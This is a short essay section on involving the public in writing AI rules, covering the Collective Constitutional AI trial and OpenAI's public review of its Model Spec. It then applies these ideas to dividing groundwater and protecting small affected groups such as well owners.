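### Letting the public help write the rules

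People could also help write an agent's rules before anyone has to challenge them. Kolt and colleagues cite two trials as exceptions to the general lack of public participation in AI alignment.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a language model should follow. Participants voted online on one another's proposals and could add their own. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a set of principles, trained a model on them, and compared it with a model trained on principles written by the AI company Anthropic.

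The publicly guided model showed less social bias on a standard test and performed about as well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Public input therefore doesn't have to make a model less capable. But the researchers decided which statements to combine and how to word them for training, so they kept much of the control.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge answers from its models, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. They were commenting on rules OpenAI had already written, and OpenAI decided which changes to accept.

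Neither trial required people to divide something they all needed. Participants can often agree that a chatbot should be fair, but the company and the town would still disagree about which of them should give up 5,000 acre-feet.

A random sample could also miss the people with the most to lose. If 3% of a basin's residents depended on shallow wells, a panel of 100 would include about three of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people a system could harm most, partly because they often know more about the harm. A groundwater agency could reserve places for household well owners and tenant farmers, and adopt a rule only if it had majority support within each group and overall. That would protect small groups, but it would also let any of them block a change, so the agency would still need a fallback rule for when they could not agree.
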